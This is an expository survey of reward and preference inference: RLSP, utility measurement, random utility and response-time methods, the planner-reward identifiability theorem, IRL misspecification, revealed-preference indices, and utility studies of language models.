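Sometimes the learner sees no actions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that arrives in a house where Alice has been living. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, Alice has probably been walking around it. The robot can infer that it should do the same, even if nobody mentions the vase.

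Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that Alice has been acting for *T* steps with a softmax policy. Her reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of broken vases, with unknown weights *θ*. The probability of the observed state *s*₀ is a sum over all the ways she could have reached it:

p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(past, s₀|θ).

The algorithm searches for weights that make this probability high, favoring small weights. For each possible past, it calculates the change in the weights that would make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, giving more influence to pasts that are more probable given the observed state. It calculates this average step by step, so it doesn't have to list every past.

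Suppose Alice has two equally quick routes across the room, and one goes over the vase. If she doesn't care about vases, the vase has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving one crossing and a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten. If she cares a lot, it will almost certainly survive. An intact vase is weak evidence that she cares after one crossing and strong evidence after ten. If neither route goes near the vase, it survives either way and the robot learns nothing.

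An inferred reward of this kind is usually very high in the current state, so a robot that maximised it alone would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore added it to a stated task reward that could leave out something Alice cared about. They compared the result with the task reward alone and with adding either of two side-effect penalties, one for any change in the features and one for making other states harder to reach. They tuned the weight of the added term for each method.

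| Test | Task reward alone | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | Reward inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Picking apples, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keeping a toy train running, stated in the task | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
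| Keeping a toy train running, not stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that was penalized for changes broke the moving train to keep it in the same place. In the apple test, two apples in a basket were enough for the algorithm to infer a reward that made the robot pick more. When one of two batteries was missing and the train was running, the algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted a running train and that she disliked batteries, because the state contained almost no evidence to separate the two.

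The robot failed the distant-vase test when it was given Alice's starting point. When it instead assigned equal probability to every starting point, its inference included pasts in which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase. In the other tests, this uncertainty made little difference to the robot's behavior.

The assumed length of the past matters more. If it is too short, many goals could explain the few actions Alice took, and the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she cared about what she was trying to do. For example, if the robot assumes that Alice has been acting for 100 steps and she has picked only two apples, it will conclude that she can't care much about apples.

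*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) suggests a more direct reading, in which the state itself is the option people chose. If there is a paved path and a spotless carpet, the robot can infer that people have avoided the carpet. But the learner still needs to know which other states people could have brought about. Shah and colleagues' method gets this information from its simulated pasts.

Summing over every past is practical only in small environments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method to simulated robots by training a model to generate plausible pasts backwards from the observed state. This version, Deep RLSP, recovered fairly good performance on the original task from a few states sampled from a well-trained robot's behaviour, and it could imitate some movement skills from a single state. It still needs a simulator of the environment.

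All of these methods assume that people's actions produced the current state. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the air to contain oxygen, but nothing they did put it there. A robot using their method would find no evidence that anyone cares about the oxygen.

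## From a ranking to strengths of preference

A learner that sees only which option an agent takes can recover at most a ranking, by the level-set argument. The estimates of the commuter's and Alice's rewards gave more than a ranking because they relied on the assumption that people make a mistake less often when it loses them more reward. Whether a learner needs more than a ranking depends on how the objective will be used.

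### When a ranking is enough

When the outcome of each choice is certain, a ranking is enough. A learner who knows that an agent prefers C to B and B to A can choose the agent's preferred outcome from any subset of the three.

A learner who knows only how an agent ranks outcomes can't always predict its choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that A, B and C have the values 0, 1 and 1.5 for one agent and 0, 1 and 10 for another, so both rank them in the same order. Each agent can have either B for sure or an even chance of A or C. The gamble has an expected value of 0.75 for the first agent, who therefore takes B, and 5 for the second, who takes the gamble.

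Strength of preference also matters when a choice affects several people. Suppose the agent must share an outcome with someone for whom A and B are each worth 2 and C is worth nothing. If we add their values, B is best for the pair when the agent's values are (0,1,1.5), and C is best when they are (0,1,10). Adding also assumes that a unit of value means the same for both people. Multiplying (0,1,1.5) by ten would change none of the agent's own choices, even between gambles, but it would make C the best outcome for the pair, by 15 to 12. So comparing values between people requires a judgement that we can't infer from either person's choices.

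### Choices between gambles

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that choices between gambles can determine the missing numbers for a single agent. If A has the value 0 and C has the value 1, the value of B is the chance of C that makes the agent indifferent between B and a gamble between A and C. This value is 2/3 for the first agent and 1/10 for the second.

The learner picked the 0 and the 1, so the zero point and the scale are arbitrary. The values (0,1,10) and (5,7,25), for example, lead to the same choices. But the ratios of differences are fixed. For the second agent, the step from B to C is nine times the step from A to B, whatever the scale.

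The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its comparisons are transitive, and that some mixture of A and C is as good as B. It also assumes independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which one the agent prefers. For instance, an agent that prefers B to an even chance of A or C must also prefer a 10% chance of B to a 5% chance of C, when it gets A otherwise in both cases. Many people break this rule in choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. The learner must also know what probabilities the agent assigns to the outcomes.

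Even when all the assumptions hold, the numbers may reflect the agent's attitude to risk as well as the strength of its preferences. Suppose an agent values A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, but dislikes risk and ranks gambles by the average square root of these values. It will be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, so the learner will place B halfway between A and C, although the agent's preference for C over B is three times as strong as its preference for B over A.

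In the two-peak example, no record of locally best choices could show whether the peak at 1 was higher than the peak at 4, but a gamble can. An agent at 1 could be offered a 1% chance of being moved to 4, and otherwise stay where it is. This is a small change in the probabilities, though not in the outcome. An agent that maximises expected value will accept if 4 is better than 1 and refuse if it is worse, so a search that considers only small changes in probabilities can't get stuck on the lower peak. (This argument is an original derivation.) The agent must be able to judge an outcome it has never tried, however, and such gambles are rare in practice.

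### Paying for the difference

Another way to measure differences is to ask what an agent would give up for them. Suppose it would pay up to £10 to have B instead of A, and up to £90 to have C instead of B. If every pound is worth the same to it, the second difference is nine times the first.

That assumption is reasonable for sums that are small compared with the agent's wealth. But if the agent has only £100 and values money logarithmically, giving up £90 is 22 times as bad for it as giving up £10. The same problem affects comparisons between people, because a poor person who would pay £10 for something may want it more than a rich person who would pay £90.

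### Choice frequencies

Agents often choose differently when they face the same options again. Random utility models, such as dynamic discrete choice, explain this by adding random shocks to the value of each option. In the simplest version,

P(x over y) = F( (V(x) − V(y)) / s ),

where *s* is the level of noise and *F* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A logistic curve gives the softmax rule.

Suppose an agent chooses B over A 73% of the time and C over B 98% of the time. With logistic noise, a difference in value is *s* times the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are 73 to 27 and 98 to 2, so B is worth 0.99*s* more than A, and C is worth 3.89*s* more than B. With normal noise, the differences are 0.61*s* and 2.05*s*.

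| | Logistic noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Step from B to C, relative to the step from A to B | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Values of A, B and C | (0, 1, 4.9) | (0, 1, 4.4) |
| Chance of C, with A otherwise, that is as good as B | 20% | 23% |
| Predicted choices of A over C | 7.5 in 1,000 | 3.8 in 1,000 |

The two curves differ on whether a 22% chance of C is better than B. Choices between A and C could show which curve is right, but the learner would need thousands of them.

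High choice rates also make the estimate fragile. If the 98% comes from 100 choices, the agent chose B over C only twice. One such choice would have raised the logistic ratio to 4.6, and four would have lowered it to 3.2. Agents may also sometimes choose without considering the options. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this by adding lapses, or occasional random choices, to the softmax rule. If the agent in the example lapses 3% of the time, the ratio rises to 5.1. At 4%, lapses alone explain every choice of B over C, and the step from B to C could be arbitrarily large.

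A learner with many outcomes to test can avoid choosing a curve. It can look for an outcome that the agent picks over B 73% of the time, then one that the agent picks over that outcome 73% of the time, and so on up to C. If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, these steps are all equal, so the learner can measure the gap between B and C by counting them.

But the noise may not be the same for every pair. If A and B are harder to compare than B and C, the choice rates would differ even if the two steps were equal. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out that choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. They cite an analysis from 2000 in which one data set appeared to refute expected utility when the noise was assumed to be equal for all choices, but not when it was allowed to vary.

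As with the softmax agent's reward, no number of choices can separate the noise level from the scale of the values. Someone who picks B over A 98% of the time may care more about the difference than someone who picks it 73% of the time, or may just choose more carefully.

### Response times

The option an agent chooses more often can be worse on average. Suppose *x* is better than *y* by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 4 on the other 40%. The agent usually picks *x*, although *y* is better by 1 on average.

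Response times can expose such cases, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In the example, the agent would pick *y* quickly and *x* slowly. In a test by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the learner counts how often the agent has chosen each option within every possible time limit. If *x* is never behind *y*, then *x* is at least as good as *y* on average, whatever the distribution of the noise. In the example, *y* is ahead at short limits, so the learner draws no conclusion. If the noise is symmetric, the test always finds the right preference, so a learner loses nothing by not assuming symmetry.

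Without a model of the noise, however, the learner can tell only which option is better from response times. To learn which of two differences is larger, the learner has to assume that the noise is symmetric. Suppose the agent picks *z* over *x* with probability *p* > 1/2. Among the times when the agent picked *z*, the learner finds the response time within which a fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* of those choices were made. For *p* = 0.8, this fraction is a quarter.

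The fraction works because the momentary difference between *z* and *x* is distributed symmetrically around its average. The difference falls below zero with probability 1 − *p*, so it exceeds twice its average with the same probability. The choices of *z* up to that time make up 1 − *p* of all choices, so that time is how long the agent takes when the difference is twice its average. A longer time therefore means a smaller average difference. If the time is longer for *z* against *x* than for *z* against *y*, then *x* is better than *y*, even if the learner has never seen the agent choose between *x* and *y*.

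If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the learner can use response times to predict exact choice rates for pairs it has not seen. All comparisons between pairs assume that a given difference takes equally long to notice in each. Options that take longer to read or understand would violate this assumption.

### When errors are informative

The softmax commuter revealed more about the reward than the strictly optimal one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that this gap in information can be as wide as possible. In their example, one action earns nothing and the other earns an unknown positive reward. A perfect agent always takes the rewarding action, so the learner learns nothing about the reward's size. A softmax agent with a known noise level of 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1 and 98% of the time if the reward is 4, so its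 choice rate reveals the reward exactly.

Systematic errors can also be informative. Chan and colleagues simulated people who were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, planned only a few steps ahead, or had one of several other biases. They ran the simulations in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and calculated the probability a learner who knew the type and degree of the bias would assign to the true reward. With 30 observed steps, every type except one modelled on prospect theory (which exaggerates losses relative to gains) had some degree at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person, and optimism helped most.

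A small grid world shows why. It has two rewards and a hole in the ice near the shorter route. When the larger reward is worth 4, a rational person always takes the detour towards it, whether the smaller reward is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so their behaviour depends on its value.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into a lane. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed, so a learner could gain at most 1.39 nats of information (the natural logarithm of 4). They also estimated the reward's weights with Levine and Koltun's method for locally optimal paths.

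| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Cosine between estimated and true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever their reward, so the learner could infer almost nothing about it. Drivers with shorter horizons who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake the car in front. The cosines probably overstate how well the learner recovered the weights, because the search started from the true weights.

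These experiments used only simulated people, and the gains depend on the learner having a good model of the errors. A bad model can make the inference worse than no inference.

### Utility estimates for language models

The frequency method is convenient to use on language models because a researcher can ask them the same question any number of times. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied it to 23 models and 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order.

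They then fitted a random utility model in which the value of each outcome has a normal distribution with its own mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The noise can therefore differ between outcomes, but it must be normal and independent.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the fitted value of a gamble with the average of the fitted values of its outcomes, and the gap shrank as models became more capable. This is the study's best evidence that the fitted values contain more information than a ranking, because most increasing transformations of the values would break the match.

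Mazeika and colleagues also estimated exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve to the value of saving different numbers of lives, then looked for numbers with equal value in different countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Such a rate is ordinal information, though it looks cardinal, because it shows only that two outcomes are tied, and tied outcomes stay tied under every increasing transformation. The choice of noise curve also matters little here, since an even split in the choices indicates a tie under any symmetric noise. The more serious doubt is whether the answers express a preference at all.

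Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral option. It chose the neutral option every time. When they removed that option, the unequal ratings returned. They averaged the ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so the test is not an exact replication. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that, when stating their preferences, models gave neutral answers in 48% to 100% of cases if those answers were available.

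However, forcing a model to choose does not by itself turn indifference into a preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a clear preference often pick the same letter even when the order of the options is swapped, which averages out to an even split. GPT-4o's answers could mean that it has a slight preference that shows only when it has to choose, or that training taught it to call all lives equal.

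Later studies support the rankings more than the strengths of preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fits on seven newer models, and the fitted values predicted 94% of held-out choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

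Differences in strength were much less stable. Trhlik and colleagues set the value of "no change" to zero, because a ratio of two values is meaningful only when the zero point is fixed. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate at which models exchanged money for lives varied by a factor of 1.89. In Mistral Small 4, the ratio for one pair in twenty varied by a factor of at least 155, probably because ratios become unstable when one of the values is close to zero.

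Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when an outcome gets better. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A better version should never win less often than a worse one. On average across 16 model set-ups, 59.5% of the seven-version series met this condition, even though the models almost always picked the better version when they compared two directly. Larger models did not consistently do better, but all three sizes of GPT-5.4 improved when they reasoned before answering, with the smallest rising from 25% to 58%.

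A model fails this test if it shows a single small dip, but passes if it gives all seven versions the same win rate. The versions still carried a lot of information, since a simple model based on them predicted held-out choices well. Ajayi and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt fine differences in the fitted values, but not to dismiss the values altogether.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether these preferences motivate models. They had models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for one it ranked low only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because telling them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The promised outcome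 did have some effect, as harmful ones made the work worse. So the fitted values summarise a model's answers to one kind of question, but don't measure how hard it will work for an outcome.

### Ordinalists and cardinalists

Ordinalists hold that only the ranking is real. Economists dropped strengths of preference from demand theory because the theory worked without them, and each way of bringing them back relies on a formula that the learner supplies. Even choices between gambles only rank the gambles. An agent that maximises the average of *V* also maximises the exponential of that average, so its choices do not single out *V* as the measure of strength. Different methods can also disagree, and an ordinalist would ask what fact could make either answer right. The risk-averse agent's choices between gambles implied evenly spaced values, for example, while its payments in money could imply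 that one step was three times as large as the other.

Cardinalists reply that the formulas make predictions that can fail. Once a learner has measured B at 1/10 of the way from A to C, expected utility theory predicts the agent's choice between any two gambles on those three outcomes. If those predictions succeed, the number is useful beyond the choices used to measure it. When separate methods agree, as those based on frequencies and gambles roughly did for the larger language models, a natural explanation is that they measure the same quantity. And anyone who must choose a risky treatment for a patient, or divide a budget between two groups, will weigh differences in value whether or not they write them down.

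The ordinalists are right that choices do not reveal a measure of preference strength that suits every purpose, but a learner can do without one if it uses each number for the kind of decision it came from. Values measured with gambles are a good guide to taking risks on the same agent's behalf, and payments are a good guide to its small purchases. Using either to decide whose needs come first requires an assumption about how one person's units compare with another's.

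## When the agent does not choose its best option

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent picks its best option, or the best one nearby, and makes only random slips of a known kind. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as procrastinating, misjudging odds and forgetting what they know. A learner that understood these mistakes could correct for them, and errors can reveal how strongly the agent prefers one option to another, which perfect choices don't show. However, the learner usually has to work out the mistakes from the same behaviour that it uses to infer the objective.

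### Planners and rewards

A man loses at chess to his daughter every Sunday. He may want to win but play badly, or he may want her to win and be good at losing on purpose. He may also not care about the result.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem formally. They define an agent's planner *p* as whatever turns a reward function *R* into a policy *p*(*R*), so it contains all of the agent's skills and biases. The learner sees only the policy *π* and looks for a pair (*p*,*R*) with *p*(*R*) = *π*.

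They prove that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces *π* whatever the reward is. For the man at the chessboard, all of these pairs predict exactly the same moves:

| Description of the man | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Picks the move with the highest reward | 1 for each move he makes, 0 for any other |
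| Perfectly anti-rational | Picks the move with the lowest reward | −1 for each move he makes, 0 for any other |
| Indifferent | Makes the same moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| As he really is | *p* | *R* |
| His mirror image | −*p* | −*R* |

The planner −*p* does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. Given −*R*, it therefore does what *p* does with *R*.

An assistant that has to act on the man's behalf without knowing his reward can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the man's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

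### Why more data and simpler theories do not help

If an agent always chooses optimally, a learner who watches it in enough different environments can determine its reward up to scale and zero point. This doesn't work when the learner doesn't know the agent's planner, the process that turns its reward into choices. A second agent with the opposite reward, and a planner that treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards, would make the same choices in every environment, so no new environment can separate the two. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the learner already knows the agent's whole policy, so further observation would give it no new information.

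Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints the planner and the reward. If a program prints the man's true pair, a few more lines can make it run that planner on that reward, record the resulting policy, and print the indifferent planner with a reward of zero instead. Similar additions give the perfectly rational and perfectly anti-rational pairs. The shortest program for each of these pairs is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the man's behaviour. Turning (*p*,*R*) into (−*p*,−*R*) takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what the man wants from its exact opposite.

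The true pair is probably a good deal longer than the shortest one, though Mindermann and Armstrong offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include details like these. It also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the behaviour itself doesn't contain that information. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the true pair the shortest description.

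### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. The harder these assumptions are to supply, the more serious the problem is.

People work out each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree. The daughter probably knows whether her father is letting her win. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. A learner could acquire those assumptions, for instance by training on people's judgements of one another. This should work well for ordinary conduct, but less so where the judgements differ. In a 1984 study that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically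 different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone building a clickbait filter has the same difficulty, because behaviour shows only what people click on, and clickbait is roughly what they click on but don't really want to see.

Psychologists also know a lot about particular biases, and even a weak assumption helps. If the learner assumes only that the man does better, by his own reward, than he would by moving at random, it can reject the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. When the true pair meets this assumption, its mirror image fails it, because any behavior that beats random play under *R* does worse than random play under −*R*. The perfectly rational pair survives, as do many less extreme ones. To reject those, the learner has to assume something about which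 mistakes people make or what they can care about. (This argument is an original derivation.) Partial knowledge of biases therefore does not refute the theorem, but it leaves the more manageable problem of estimating how large the mistakes are.

Another reply is to collect other kinds of evidence, such as what the man says he wants. But speech is behaviour too, so the theorem covers it, and the learner still needs an assumption about when people describe themselves accurately. Evidence from inside the agent is more promising. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, a language model, as it moves through a grid where the best action in each state is known. The data cover 200 attempts and 3,194 steps. The researchers train probes, small models that read the language model's internal activity, to detect which state it believes it is in. They can then ask whether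 a bad move came from a wrong belief, an odd preference or a failure to act on either, which they could not tell from the moves alone. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the learner has to assume that the model uses it.

### When the learner's model of the agent is wrong

In practice, learners choose a model of the agent and assume it is accurate enough. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe in an essay how this can lead to inferring the wrong objective, even when the model predicts behaviour well.

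The learner may be mistaken about the agent's options. If it thinks someone could have taken an action that was impossible for them, it may conclude that they strongly prefer to avoid that action. It may also treat something as a choice that wasn't one. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may not reflect the pilot's values.

A learner that is mistaken about what the agent knows may infer the wrong objective. For example, someone might walk to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes they knew will conclude that they wanted a walk, not a coffee. Similarly, if someone keeps resetting a password because they forget it, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may conclude that they enjoy resetting it.

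Long-term plans also make objectives harder to infer. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the plan works would bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the model that predicts best would then select the wrong motive. The available data make this worse because they are usually short records of many people rather than long records of one person.

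Steinhardt and Evans also simulate procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, and she does it on the last. The effort lowers her utility by 1, and the learner has to infer how much she values having the task done. If Alice discounted the future at a constant rate, postponing the task would discount the effort and the benefit by the same factor, so a task worth doing at all would be worth doing on the first day. But people often discount hyperbolically, steeply over the next few days and less steeply after that.

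To see how this leads to procrastination, suppose Alice divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*, and that she gets a benefit of 2.4 the day after she does the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so each day she plans to work the next day. On the last day she can't postpone any longer, and 0.2 is better than nothing, so she works.

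In the simulation, a learner that assumed constant discounting with random slips assigned a probability close to 1, after six days, to Alice valuing the task at less than the effort. When she did the task, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate went back to about where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice valuing the task so little. It avoided the mistake because its model included the right form of bias, even though it had to estimate the bias's strength.

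### Which mistakes are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which errors in the model of the agent are harmless. By one of their standards, an inferred reward is good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. They prove that two rewards rank policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, *S′*-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Suppose the reward inferred with a model meets this standard when the model is correct. It still meets the standard when the model is wrong if and only if the real agent, with reward *R*, always behaves as the model would predict for some reward that ranks policies in the same order as *R*.

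Assuming the wrong noise level for a softmax agent changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so the ranking stays the same. If the agent is more careful in some states than in others, the error is no longer a single change of scale, and the ranking can be wrong too.

A wrong discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose the commuter from the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.8. The learner can still fit the behaviour perfectly with any state values, for instance *v*(home) = 0 and *v*(office) = −10. The formula for softmax agents then gives these rewards:

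| State and action | Reward inferred with a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Home, stay | −0.69 |
| Home, go to the office | 7.31 |
| Office, stay | −2.22 |
| Office, go home | −11.61 |

At the true discount factor, staying at home forever is worth −6.93 under these rewards, while going to the office and staying there is worth −12.70. With the correct discount factor and *v*(home) = 0, every inferred reward gives −6.93 and −2.70. Changing *v*(home) adds the same amount to both totals, so the inferred rewards always favour going to the office by 4.23, which reverses the true order. Skalse and Abate prove that this error can occur with any model of the agent that predicts the same behaviour after potential shaping. They prove that a similar error can occur with any model that predicts the same behaviour after *S′*-redistribution, when the learner is wrong about the transitions. Both results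 cover all the standard models. Even the policies that are optimal for the inferred reward may not be optimal for the true one.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of such errors. They first remove from each reward everything that potential shaping and *S′*-redistribution could have added, then rescale the rest to a standard length. Half the distance between two of the resulting rewards is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. By this measure, very mild errors in the model of the agent can lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, if a softmax agent picks the first of two actions 50.1% of the time, the learner infers that the first is better. A tiny flaw in the model or the data that changes this to 49.9% would make the learner infer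 that the second is better.

Joar Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning if slight errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward. That conclusion seems too strong, because these theorems describe the worst case. The learner in the commuter example went wrong only because it chose strange state values, which someone with reasonable expectations about commuters would not have chosen. It also doesn't matter much if the learner misranks two actions that the agent can barely tell apart.

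Some practical evidence points the other way. Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a system that Google trained on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But the system recommends routes on the same kinds of roads it was trained on, and errors in the learned reward do the least harm when the environment stays the same.

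### How far a shopper is from consistency

Many real records of purchases fail GARP, so economists also measure by how much.

The best-known measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. In the earlier example that violated GARP, the agent spent 8 on (4,2) on Monday, when (1,3) would have cost 7. On Tuesday it spent 13 on (1,3), when (4,2) would have cost 12. Suppose we count a bundle as rejected only if it cost at most a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. If *e* is just below 12/13, Tuesday's purchase no longer counts as a rejection of (4,2), and the contradiction disappears. The index is the upper limit of the fractions that leave no contradiction. It is 1 for a fully consistent record and 12/13, or about 0.92, for this one, which therefore fits an agent that wastes about 8% of its budget.

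Varian's index allows a separate fraction for each purchase, so for the same record it would adjust only Tuesday's. The Houtman–Maks index counts how many purchases one must discard to restore consistency, here one of the two.

Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no such index for increasing, continuous objectives can be both accurate and continuous. An accurate index gives a perfect score only to consistent records, and a continuous index does not change much when the data change slightly. In their example, an agent spends 12 on (2,5) at prices (1,2) and 12 on (4,4) at prices (2,1). On the first occasion (4,4) would also have cost 12, and on the second (2,5) would have cost only 9, so the record violates GARP. If the second purchase moves slightly along its budget line, to (3.99,4.02), the violation disappears, because that bundle would have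 cost 12.03 on the first occasion, more than the agent spent. The score of an accurate index, such as Houtman–Maks, has to jump between these two records, while a continuous index, such as Afriat's or Varian's, has to give both a perfect score.

In practice this is a minor problem, because a perfect score on the standard continuous indices at least guarantees that some arbitrarily small change to the purchases would make them consistent. A more serious problem for a learner who wants the objective itself is that, under most of the standard indices, there is usually no best-fitting objective. In the example, some objectives come arbitrarily close to explaining the record, but none explains it exactly, so a better one always exists. Economists can avoid this by considering only objectives of a particular form, but then the answer depends on the form.

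Chen and colleagues propose reporting only the comparisons on which all sufficiently good fits agree. They call one bundle robustly preferred to another if we can find an objective such that every objective fitting the choices at least as well ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. They apply this to American households' supermarket purchases and ask how much more of other drinks would compensate a household for a 25% cut in soda. Three indices of fit gave broadly similar answers, and Varian's gave the narrowest bounds.

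A high consistency score isn't evidence that the fitted objective describes what is good for the shopper, because the indices measure only how closely the purchases fit some objective. Someone who always overestimates how much they will enjoy ice cream can score perfectly, and so can an agent stuck at a local optimum that is worse than its best option. The planner theorem concerns which objective the agent has.

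### Several imperfect demonstrators

A learner who can watch several agents with the same objective but different weaknesses may do better than any of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the learner knows an upper bound *ε* on how much total reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps all the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss stays within its bound. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards but never enlarge it.

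In a simplified example, a route has two junctions, each with a shortcut. One driver knows only the first shortcut and another knows only the second. Let *a* and *b* be the gains from the two shortcuts, and suppose neither driver loses more than *ε*. The first driver loses *b* by missing the second shortcut, so *b* is at most *ε*. Likewise, *a* is at most *ε*. Many rewards satisfy these bounds, including one under which all routes are equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators beat some clearly worse baseline by the most. If the baseline is a driver who takes no shortcuts, this gives *a* = *b* = *ε*. The best route under that reward takes both shortcuts, which neither driver did.

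The maximum entropy method would infer the wrong objective here. Each driver takes one shortcut and misses the other, so in the combined data each shortcut looks no better than the long road. With twenty shortcuts and twenty drivers who each know a different one, any given shortcut would be missed 95% of the time, and the learner would infer that shortcuts are bad.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 time-saving portals. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, every demonstrator knew a single portal. The table shows how much the truly best policy loses under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps. Lower values are better.

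| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Shared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Shared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

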